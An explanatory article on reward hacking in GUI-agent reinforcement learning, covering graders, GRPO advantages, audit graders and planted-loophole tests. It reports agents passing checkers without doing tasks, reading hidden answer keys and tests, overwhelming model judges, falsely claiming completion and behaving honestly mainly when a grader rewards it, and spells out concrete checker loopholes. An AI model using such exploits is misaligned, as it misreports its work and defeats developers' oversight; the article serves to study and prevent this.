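# Reward and environment designs that penalize shortcuts in GUI agent reinforcement learning

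## How GUI agents are trained by reinforcement, and what a shortcut is

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical user interface. It reads the screen, usually as a screenshot, and clicks, types or swipes as a person would. A user might ask one to tidy a spreadsheet, text a friend or find an old order on a shopping site. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate recorded demonstrations, but these cover only a limited set of screens. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for turning to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

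The score is an indirect measure of whether the user got what they asked for, because a program can usually test only some sign of that, such as whether a file exists or a database row has changed. An agent trained hard against such a test can learn to pass it without doing the task. Researchers have proposed many designs to prevent this, from stricter checkers to penalties for changes nobody requested, and each alters some step of the training cycle.

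### The training cycle

Training needs software that the agent can break safely. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that a half-trained agent on the open web might delete data or buy a $5,000 item. Three resettable environments recur in this work. *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, each with a script that inspects the machine afterwards. *AndroidWorld* (2024), by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, has 116 phone tasks across 20 apps, with details such as names and dates drawn at random for each attempt. *WebArena* (2023), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, has 812 tasks on self-hosted, working versions of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system.

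Developers use all three as benchmarks and also train agents in them or on tasks modeled on them. Scores have risen a great deal. The best model in the original OSWorld experiments completed 12.24% of the tasks, while *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the corrected version. On the much longer tasks introduced in *OSWorld 2.0*, the best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%.

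A cycle starts with an instruction, such as a request to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The training system restores a virtual machine from a saved snapshot and opens the presentation in it. (AndroidWorld even sets the phone's clock to the same minute of October 15, 2023 before every task.) Resetting lets the agent attempt one task several times from the same point, and the update at the end of the cycle depends on these repeated attempts.

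The agent then receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as a click at a given pixel. This repeats with a new screenshot each time until the agent declares itself finished or runs out of steps. In OSWorld, the agent ends with DONE to declare the task finished or FAIL to declare it impossible. Thirty OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit on them by choosing FAIL. One complete attempt, from the starting state to the last action, is called a rollout.

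A grader then scores the rollout. Some graders are checkers, which are programs that read files, databases or application state. Others are judges, which are models that score the rollout from its screenshots and actions or by inspecting the computer itself. OSWorld uses a checker that first prepares the computer, for example by saving a file or reopening an application, then copies out the relevant data and runs the task's evaluation function on it. Both kinds of grader usually give a single outcome reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to Hu and colleagues, this reward typically arrives after 50 to 200 steps with no feedback along the way. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better-scoring rollouts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

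### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is behavior in a single rollout, or attempt at a task, that earns reward from the training grader without achieving what the user asked, or by means the user would reject. The more common term is reward hacking, which researchers use in two senses. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, applies it to an agent that obtains reward without accomplishing the intended task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses it to mean that the trained reward goes up while the true objective goes down. The first sense describes a single attempt and the second a whole training run, so the first can apply without the second. For example, an agent might take shortcuts on a tenth of its tasks while getting better at the rest.

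Published checkers leave many ways to pass without doing the task as asked. One OSWorld task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet that opens at 260%. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed the benchmark, found that the checker tests only whether the zoom level went down, so an unreadable 10% would pass. AndroidWorld's check for creating and saving a drawing tests only that the file exists. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of an evaluator that checks a route's waypoints and would therefore reward a driving route when the user wanted to walk.

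Reviewers can find loopholes like these by reading code, but *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark whose agents act through tool calls, describes one that emerged during training. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and produced false passes. Adding a general style check stopped this behavior.

An agent that makes an honest mistake, such as misreading a date and booking the wrong day, normally gets no reward, because a decent checker fails the attempt. Mistakes that pass the checker are more awkward. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing attempts, mostly from coding benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They call an unearned pass a "violation" only if there is evidence that the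 agent had a way to bypass the evaluation or misrepresent its work, that it intended to use it, and that this was relevant to the grade.

That is a sensible standard for accusing a model of cheating, but it works less well for training, because intent is not an input to the update. If the grader passes a blunder every time, the blunder gets the same reinforcement as a deliberate exploit and will likely become a habit. Intent is also hard to agree on. Two of the researchers independently labeled 39 attempts. They agreed on 34 when judging only whether the agent had earned the pass, and on 31 when they also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes.

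An unexpected route to the right result is also not a shortcut. OSWorld scores the final state, and Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, while scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents solve many of these nominally graphical tasks from the command line. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure clicking skill, but not for a user who wanted some blank cells filled, as long as the cells now hold the right values.

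Random grader error is a separate, milder problem. Suppose a grader wrongly passes a share *a* of failed rollouts and wrongly fails a share *b* of successful ones, regardless of what the agent did in them. The average reward is then 1 − *b* for a success and *a* for a failure, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. If both error rates are 10%, the difference is 0.8 instead of 1, so the agent learns more slowly but is still rewarded more for succeeding.

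Amazon AGI Lab warns that the algorithm will optimize for a verifier's noise. This seems too strong for random errors but about right for errors that depend on the agent's behavior, because the agent can learn to trigger those at will. Most errors in real verifiers probably depend on behavior, since a verifier that omits a condition omits it every time.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user wants notifications silenced, and the agent edits a settings file instead of using the menu. If the notifications stop, the edit is legitimate because it did what the user asked. But some programs ignore an edited file until they restart, or overwrite it when they close. If the setting never takes effect and the agent passes only because the checker reads nothing but the file, the edit is a shortcut. It is also a shortcut, even if it works, when the user had told the agent to leave configuration files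 alone.

Claiming completion without saving is harder to classify. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) shows a simpler, related case in which an OSWorld agent reported turning on Do Not Disturb when it had not. A false report becomes a shortcut only if the grader rewards it, as a judge might if it relied on the agent's closing message. If a checker reads the actual setting and gives a reward of 0, the false report is an ordinary failure.

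When an agent leaves a document unsaved, the screen can mislead. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a saved file among the things that screenshots may not reveal. OSWorld can also hide the missing save. When its evaluation saves the file before checking it, an agent that never saved still passes. Whether that pass is a shortcut depends on the request. A user who has the document open and asks the agent to sort a column probably gets what they wanted, but a user who wants a file to send tomorrow does not.

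In the last case, the agent writes the requested report and also deletes an unrelated file. If it deleted the file to make room for the report on a full disk, the rollout contains a shortcut. If the deletion did nothing for the task, it is better described as a side effect, since the reward would have been the same without it. Under an outcome reward, every action in a passing rollout usually gets the same credit, so the update reinforces the deletion in either case.

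### How the update treats shortcuts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for the update. The agent makes several rollouts of one task from the same starting state, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. *MobileRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes this out for phone agents, with each rollout receiving an "advantage" based on that comparison.

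A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is its reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. The update makes the actions in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and the actions in one with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms limit how far the model can move. Dividing by σ rescales the whole group without changing any signs, so the example leaves it out.

Take a group of eight rollouts: two honest successes, two shortcuts and four plain failures.

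| | Grader accepts the shortcuts | Grader rejects the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each honest success | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Each shortcut | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Each failure | −0.5 | −0.25 |

If the grader accepts the shortcuts, the update cannot tell them from honest work, and half of all the encouragement goes to them. Rejecting them turns their advantage negative and also strengthens the push toward honest success. (With σ put back, the values are +1 and −1 in the first column, and about +1.73 and −0.58 in the second.)

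The problem is worse on hard tasks. Suppose the two honest successes were failures instead, so that the group held two accepted shortcuts and six failures. The mean would be 0.25 and each shortcut would get +0.75, more than it got when the group also included honest successes. If the grader rejected the shortcuts, all eight rollouts would score 0, every advantage would be 0, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. Xu and colleagues sample a task less often once it has gone two full rounds of training without any reward, and later drop it for good. This saves computation, but it also means that a hard task might stay in the training set just because its checker accepts shortcuts.

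A bonus for speed can further favor shortcuts. Xu and colleagues reduce the reward of a successful rollout according to how much longer it is than the shortest success on that task. Hu and colleagues describe this as a way to suppress reward hacking. It does discourage padding, but the shortest rollout accepted as a success may well be a shortcut. At the strongest setting of Xu and colleagues' formula, an accepted 5-step shortcut would earn 1, while a genuine 20-step success on the same task would earn 0.25.

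A stricter grader can also reject honest successes. If it fails one of the two in the original group, the mean reward falls to 0.125. The remaining success then gets +0.875, and the rejected one gets −0.125, the same as a shortcut. Epoch AI found a checker in OSWorld that could do this. The instruction asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the checker also requires the time to be 12 PM on both days. This problem may not be rare, since Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeekJudge* that people re-checking disputed rollouts agreed with a model judge more often than with the rule-based checker.

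### Where a designer can intervene

A designer who finds a shortcut can change what the grader accepts, which actions the agent can take, or what the environment allows. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a system that generates training tasks together with their graders, takes the first approach. It scans each new grader's code and rejects any that gives credit just because a file exists, since an agent could pass by creating an empty file at the right path.

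Changing which actions an agent can take is a less precise way to prevent shortcuts. Removing the terminal, for example, blocks legitimate uses of it along with the shortcuts. Adding an action can also help. Without one like OSWorld's FAIL, which lets an agent declare a task impossible, an agent given an impossible task can earn reward only by fooling the grader.

The environment in *Multi-step SWE* runs the agent's code under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. OSWorld's machines are connected to the internet, so a model could in principle download part of the target state from the public dataset, according to Epoch AI, which knows of no case where one did.

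What the agent learns depends on whether the grader rejects a shortcut or the environment prevents it. When the grader rejects it, a rollout that takes the shortcut gets a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group succeeds. An environment that prevents the shortcut keeps it from working in training, so the agent gets less practice at declining shortcuts that work and might still take one on a user's computer.

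Environment repairs are also easy to get wrong. When Luo and colleagues blocked recorded exploits in existing benchmarks, they found that the protected information could still be reached another way. So they ran new attempts on the repaired tasks and audited the new passes by the original standard. None of the attempts they evaluated against the final patches reached the protected information.

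## Measuring shortcuts with a second grader kept out of training

When an agent's pass rate rises during training, the agent may be completing more tasks, taking more shortcuts, or both, and it is often impossible to tell which from the training logs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) The grader gives the same rewards whether or not some of the answers it accepts are wrong, so training produces the same record in both cases, and a monitor that reads only that record can't distinguish them.

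The demonstration uses a small language model rather than a GUI agent. The model had to rewrite a string of digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the earlier digits wrong. After training with GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first trained the model on a mixture that included copied hints, so the result shows how large this gap can get but not how often it occurs.

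### J, G and unconfirmed gain

A second grader can supply the missing information. The training grader provides the reward as usual, and an audit grader scores the same rollouts without affecting the update. Call the pass rate under the training grader J and the pass rate under the audit grader G. Over a training run,

unconfirmed gain = ΔJ − ΔG

where Δ is the change from the start of the run to the end. If J rises from 40% to 60% while G rises from 35% to 50%, the unconfirmed gain is 5 points.

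The measure uses changes in score because one grader may be stricter than the other before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for language models that a judge scores against a list of criteria. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. In the paper's medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger audit judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The paper concedes that an audit judge whose errors change along with the model could produce the same pattern. For example, a GUI agent might learn a valid way of doing a task that an outdated checker marks as a failure.

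Unconfirmed gain can also hide growing disagreement between the graders, because J − G is the share of rollouts that only the training grader passes minus the share that only the audit grader passes. Suppose both shares grow from 5% to 15%, the first because of shortcuts and the second because the training grader wrongly fails more honest work. The unconfirmed gain is then zero, even though the agent takes three times as many shortcuts. The two kinds of disagreement are therefore worth logging separately.

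### SeekJudge and three other rewards

Wan and colleagues measured unconfirmed gain in GUI agents while testing their own judge, SeekJudge, which separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. SeekJudge uses one 9-billion-parameter model in four roles. Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and records what changed. Ground identifies which button or field each click hit. These notes form a text timeline of the rollout. Seek reads the timeline and can send questions about single screenshots to Analyze for up to eight rounds.

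Seek then gives the rollout seven scores, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. It also puts each step into one of nine classes. A small regression model turns the rollout's scores into a single number S, and each class has a fixed step score s, from +0.15 for completing a subgoal to −0.15 for a wrong action or a false claim of completion. The reward for rollout i, which has N_i steps, is

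R_i = S_i + (2 / N_i) × (sum of the step scores in rollout i)

Averaging stops the agent from earning more reward just by taking more steps, and it keeps the step term between -0.3 and 0.3. As usual with GRPO, every step of a rollout gets the same advantage.

Wan and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, separately on three OSWorld domains, which were the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system itself. Each run lasted 75 steps, and each step used eight tasks with eight rollouts per task. The task sets were small. Chrome had 23 training tasks and 23 test tasks, Impress had 24 and 23, and the operating system had 12 of each.

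They compared four rewards: OSWorld's checkers, SeekJudge, and the earlier judges CUAJudge and OS-Themis. OSWorld's checkers also audited every training rollout and scored the test tasks. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three domains. All columns but the last are in percentage points.

| Training grader | ΔJ | ΔG | Unconfirmed gain | J − G at start | J − G at end | Test success |
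|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld checkers | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

The checkers did not confirm about five-sixths of the rise under CUAJudge. CUAJudge was stricter than the checkers at the start of training and much more lenient by the end, so comparing the two on the untrained agent's rollouts would not have revealed the later leniency.

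OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain of the three judges, but the agent trained with it did about as badly on the test tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis's pass rate stayed well below the checkers' throughout, so it was probably failing many rollouts that had honestly completed the task. A judge that failed every rollout would reward no shortcuts, but it would also give the agent nothing to learn from. A small unconfirmed gain is therefore a good sign only if the agent also does well on the test tasks.

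The zero for the checkers is even less informative, because the checkers were used to audit themselves. If an agent learned the shortcut in OSWorld's zoom task, which is to make the spreadsheet too small to read, J and G would rise together.

Wan and colleagues emphasize that SeekJudge did better than the checkers on the test tasks. Averaged over both models and all three domains, the difference was 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. On Qwen3-VL-8B alone, it was 1.5 points, and the same noise estimate implies a standard error of about 1.6, so that model provides little evidence either way. The noise estimate comes from only three pairs of repeated runs and doesn't include variation from the choice of test tasks. With 12 operating-system tasks, each one is worth about 8 points of that domain's score. I think SeekJudge did about as well as the checkers, perhaps better.

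The comparison between judges is also weakened by how SeekJudge's scores were turned into a reward. The researchers fitted the regression model on about 1,000 rollouts from the untrained agents, using labels from the same OSWorld checkers that were later used for the audit. This pulled J toward G in advance, while CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such adjustment. In one domain, Impress with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the researchers also tried a version fitted without any of the agent's rollouts. Test success was 36.5%, against 38.8% with the original fit and 30.4% with the checkers. SeekJudge therefore kept most of its advantage there, but this test covers only success rates, so the original fit may still have kept the unconfirmed gain down to 4.2 points.

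### Which parts of SeekJudge mattered

On the same model and domain, a plain pass-or-fail reward from SeekJudge gave 35.9% test success, the continuous score S gave 33.6%, and adding the step term gave 38.8%. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of almost 3 points, so these results are weak evidence for the step term.

A stronger version gave each step its own score on top of the rollout's reward, so that steps in one rollout could get different advantages. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, this changed test success by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points on Chrome, Impress and operating system tasks. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the changes were −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 points. The two largest changes are in opposite directions, and both are on the operating system tasks, which number 12 in the test set, so they may well be noise.

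The researchers also removed parts of the judge and tested it on human-labeled rollouts, this time with larger models in its roles. They measured F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Without the questions about single screenshots, F1 fell from 74.9 to 72.6 for judging whole rollouts and from 45.7 to 38.7 for spotting wrong steps. Removing Condense as well lowered the scores to 67.1 and 34.3.

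Another test suggests why judges that read many screenshots at once make mistakes. Wan and colleagues took 123 rollouts whose outcome a single screenshot could settle, and always showed CUAJudge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same rollout, F1 fell from 68 to 61. Meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the problem seems to be the competing content rather than the length. The extra screenshots also made the judge more likely to pass a rollout, and the share of its passes that were correct fell from 56% to 45%.

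An agent might be able to exploit this by taking more steps, which could explain some of CUAJudge's unconfirmed gain. However, the experiment capped training rollouts at 15 steps and did not test this.

### When the audit grader is wrong

Unconfirmed gain is accurate only if the audit grader is. Wan and colleagues ran a separate model judge on about 1,000 rollouts from another dataset, and it disagreed with the rule-based checkers on 71 of them. A person reviewed these 71 without knowing which grader gave which verdict, and agreed with the judge on 48. The checkers were therefore wrong on nearly 5% of the rollouts, not counting any where both graders made the same mistake.

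Errors on that scale make SeekJudge's 4.2 points hard to interpret. They could reflect shortcuts, or real successes that the checkers wrongly marked as failures more often as the agent improved. CUAJudge's 25 points are much harder to attribute to checker errors. Reading a sample of the disputed rollouts would settle the question for both.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids audit errors by using a task whose true score a computer can calculate exactly. In this task, which doesn't involve GUIs, a language model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that mattered, such as the tool or the user's role. The researchers trained a model against several flawed graders while an exact grader scored every rollout.

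One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite nearly everything. This grader scored it 0.940 by the end, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another grader used an outdated copy of the policy and scored the model more than 0.3 below its true score by the end. The model's true score still rose to 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, about as high as with the exact reward, because GRPO depends mainly on how answers are ranked and the outdated grader mostly ranked better answers above worse ones.

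A third grader checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. Its score reached the maximum almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 updates provided no learning signal. Training with OS-Themis also lacked useful signal, but because the grader was too strict rather than too easy.

The researchers could predict much of this before training by measuring how often each grader preferred the worse of two answers. Among graders that made this mistake equally often, those that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. Generous graders also did more damage in replications, but the size of the difference was uncertain and the amount of damage varied a lot. Developers of GUI agents could run a rough version of the same test on pairs of rollouts that people have already ranked.

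Two graders can also miss the same shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions, using a judge that gave credit for each item on a list of criteria. Three stronger judges audited the results. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three auditors rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

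After this apparent success for the strong judge, the researchers asked the same auditors to compare answers from before and after training. The auditors preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when given the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the trained model wrote longer, more complete answers with more mistakes. Similarly, a checker and a judge that use the same list of success conditions could both pass a GUI agent that deleted a file the list doesn't cover.

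### Keeping the audit separate

An audit grader stops being independent once developers use it to choose between models or adjust the reward. If five versions of an agent are equally good, and each measured success rate has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will overstate that version's true success rate by 2.3 points on average. Wan and colleagues avoid one form of this bias by averaging test success over all five evaluations in a run instead of reporting the best.

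Repeatedly adjusting a grader on a few examples can make it look more reliable than it is on a larger set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves using a judge's feedback. The researchers tuned the judge on 15 examples until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

Using audits in training can still be worthwhile. Moya and colleagues used the true labels of audited answers to correct the training update, so as to discourage wrong answers the grader had accepted. On the digit task, correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. But because these audits were part of training, the researchers needed the right answers to measure the result. A GUI developer who used audits this way would need another grader, or human reviewers,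 to find out whether it had worked.

### How many passes to review

People can do the auditing themselves on a sample of rollouts. If the aim is to find shortcuts that earned reward, the sample should come from rollouts that the training grader passed. Suppose reviewers check 200 such passes at random and find 10 shortcuts. The estimated rate is 5%, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015

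or 1.5 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 2% and 8%.

Finding no shortcuts in a sample of 200 passing rollouts would suggest that they are rare, but would not rule them out. If 1.5% of passing rollouts were shortcuts, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A run the size of Wan and colleagues' produces 4,800 rollouts. If half of them passed, a rate of 1.5% would mean 36 rewarded shortcuts.

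Changes over time are harder to measure. Reviewers would need to check about 540 passes at each point in time for a rise from 5% to 8% to be two standard errors above zero.

These figures assume that the passes are independent, which they usually aren't, because rollouts of the same task share the same checker and the same loophole. If 200 passes came from 25 tasks with eight rollouts each, and the correlation within a task were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 44 independent passes. The standard error would be 3.3 points instead of 1.5. Reviewing one or two passes from each of many tasks is better than reviewing many passes from a few.

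Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly flag 3% of honest passes, about six of the ten apparent shortcuts would be false alarms. Wan and colleagues deliberately filled a benchmark with hard cases, and an independent expert agreed with its final labels only 80.9% of the time.

With a second automatic grader, reviewers can concentrate on the passes it rejects, since shortcuts are likely to be more common there. They should still check a random sample of the passes that both graders accept, because shortcuts that both graders miss will appear only in that group. They then need to weight each group's results by the number of passes in it.

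### Planting loopholes

Another way to catch shortcuts is to give the agent a chance to take one and watch whether it does. This happened by accident in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. One test case was impossible to pass honestly, and the runs that passed it had read the answer key.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds loopholes to text games such as Wordle. The agent gets a simulated file system that contains a hidden solution or source code with an exploitable bug, and a program records any use of either. In two-player games, the agent can also read or edit the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, agents exploited a planted loophole in 17.2% of trajectories, where each trajectory was three games in a row.

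The hacking rate depended heavily on the loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bugs in 28% of trajectories, so a model that avoids one loophole may still exploit another. In smaller experiments, most models took more shortcuts as the games got harder, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. It puts the reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and logs every time an agent opens them. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them on 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and it still opened the files on 16.3% of tasks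 when told not to read that folder.

The researchers describe these rates as a lower bound on reward hacking, since an agent can cheat in ways other than the ones they planted. But the rates may not be a strict lower bound, because not every recorded access is clearly a shortcut. The note in the folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had, and offered to redo the task without them. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on whether the user would have objected.

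The method should also work for GUI agents. For instance, a designer could leave a spreadsheet of expected answers on the desktop and log whether the agent opens it. It would be safer to do this only in audit rollouts. In training, the agent would learn to look for similar files if using the spreadsheet raised its reward, and might learn only to avoid that particular file if opening it were penalized.

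### Agents that learn to please graders

Even a well-designed audit can miss an agent that does the right thing only because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task.

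Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The model from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so its honesty depended much less on what it had learned about the grader.

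Suppose the training grader and the audit grader both check that a GUI agent saved a file. An agent that saves files to satisfy graders would get the same scores as one that saves them because the user asked, and neither would show an unconfirmed gain. The two might behave differently only on a user's computer, where nothing suggests that anyone will check. Keeping the audit grader out of training prevents updates from fitting the agent to that grader's verdicts, but the agent can still guess what a typical grader checks.

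This remains a conjecture for GUI agents because the experiments involved text and code. The invented documents may also have had side effects, since both copies of the earlier version broke promises less often than the original. Still, rewarded shortcuts may make the problem worse. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on coding tests, its behavior shifted toward the grader's described preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

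An easier check for GUI agents would be to run the same tasks with and without signs of grading, such as benchmark-style instructions or a visible test folder, and have the audit grader score both sets. If shortcuts or failures are more common without those signs, the pass rates from training overstate how well the agent will perform for users.

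## Program checkers that test several conditions

The zoom and drawing checkers described earlier are easy to satisfy because each tests a single fact. The obvious fix is to test more. A multi-condition checker breaks a request into separate conditions, such as the right formula in a cell and the right number format, tests each one on the final state, and combines the results into a reward. How it combines them affects what the agent learns and how heavily honest work is penalized.

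### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

Suppose a checker tests n conditions, and let c_i be 1 if the rollout meets condition i and 0 if it doesn't. A strict conjunction pays only for complete work:

R = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n

Partial credit gives each condition a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

R = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_n c_n

If a checker has two equally weighted conditions, work that meets only one earns 0 under a conjunction and 0.5 with partial credit. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages in three groups of eight rollouts, again without dividing by σ.

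| Group | Rollout | Conjunction | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 half-finished, 6 failed | Half-finished | 0 | +0.375 |
| | Failed | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1 complete, 4 half-finished, 3 failed | Complete | +0.875 | +0.625 |
| | Half-finished | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| | Failed | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 6 complete, 2 half-finished | Complete | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| | Half-finished | −0.75 | −0.375 |

Partial credit helps most in the first group, where requiring every condition to pass gives the agent nothing to learn from. In the second group, it still encourages half-finished work, because a score of 0.5 is above the group's average. It discourages stopping halfway only once the average rises above 0.5.

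Partial credit also gives the agent less incentive to finish a task as the unfinished part gets smaller. *CUA-Gym*, which uses partial credit, includes a task in which the agent copies 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, adds two columns of formulas, highlights the discrepancies, builds a summary sheet and draws a pie chart. A rollout that skips only the chart scores 0.85. If seven rollouts skip the chart and one completes the task, the complete rollout has an advantage of +0.13, compared with +0.875 under a conjunction. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, would make the two advantages identical, but *CUA-Gym* omits this division because it amplifies noise in groups with nearly equal scores.

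An agent usually gains nothing by stopping early, since trying the last step can only add to its score. The exception is when a failed last step can spoil the earlier work. An agent that has 0.85 and would lose all of it if the step failed should attempt the step only if it succeeds more than 85% of the time.

An agent can also sometimes meet one condition without doing any part of the task. Another *CUA-Gym* task asks for VS Code, a code editor, to treat *.config files as JSON and *.tmpl files as HTML. The checker gives 0.35 if the settings contain any file association, so a rule for an unrelated file type would earn it. In a third task, the agent has to pad employee IDs with zeros using the spreadsheet function TEXT. The checker gives 0.30 if each formula refers to the right cell, but the code only looks for the cell's name, so typing "A2" to "A6" down the column as plain text would earn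 the 0.30. A checker that required every condition to hold would give no reward in either case.

However, a conjunction penalizes honest work more heavily when the checker fails to recognize it. The same padding checker searches each formula for the string "00000". The formula =TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5)) produces the right result and uses TEXT as requested, but it doesn't contain that string. An agent that used this formula throughout would earn 0.30, the same as for typing the cell names, but 0 under a conjunction.

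Every added condition is another chance for this kind of mistake. If each condition wrongly rejects a share b of honest successes, and these errors are independent, a conjunction of n conditions wrongly rejects

1 − (1 − b)^n

of them. With b at 2% and seven conditions, that is 13%. With partial credit, the same errors would cost the average honest success only 2% of its reward. Seven conditions is not unusual. *CUA-Gym* has a seven-condition checker for a slide deck, and part of it searches for phrases such as "2 sprint", which a slide promising the work in "two sprints" would not match.

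### Testing a checker on wrong answers

One way to find these gaps is to run the checker on states whose correct scores are known. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) automate this with SCOPE-Gen, a system that generates desktop tasks for training. It uses four different language models in sequence. The first writes the instruction, the second builds the starting state, and the third writes the checker. The fourth builds a correct final state and several near misses, which contain plausible agent errors such as a wrong value, an omitted step or a partly completed step.

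An ordinary program, not a model, then runs the checker e on all of these states. It accepts the checker only if

e(s₀) = 0, e(s⁺) = 1, and e(s_k⁻) < 1 for every k

where s₀ is the starting state, s⁺ is the correct final state and the s_k⁻ are the near misses. If any of these fails, the evidence goes back to the model that wrote the checker. After each repair, the fourth model builds a new correct state and new near misses, so the checker cannot pass just by fitting the old ones. SCOPE-Gen discards a task that still fails after two repairs.

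One example uses an employee timesheet. The agent has to enter =B5\*C5\*24 in cell D5, show the result to two decimal places and save the workbook. (Spreadsheets store times as fractions of a day, hence the 24.) The checker gave these scores:

| State of the workbook | Score |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 |
| Correct formula, wrong number format | 0.5 |
| Correct number format, wrong formula | 0.5 |
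| Both correct | 1 |
| Both correct, with unrelated cells A1 and F10 changed | 1 |

The last row is a separate test for false fails. It confirms that the checker does not compare the whole workbook with a stored answer, which would penalize an agent for harmless differences. A checker that passes this test needs some other protection against side effects, because an agent could overwrite the timesheet's title and still earn full reward.

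The acceptance test has two weaknesses for reinforcement learning. It only requires near misses to score below 1, so a checker that gave 0.95 for the wrong number format would pass. It also uses only one correct state, so a checker that accepted a single way of writing a formula would pass if the fourth model happened to write it that way. Adding several correct solutions to the test would be an easy improvement.

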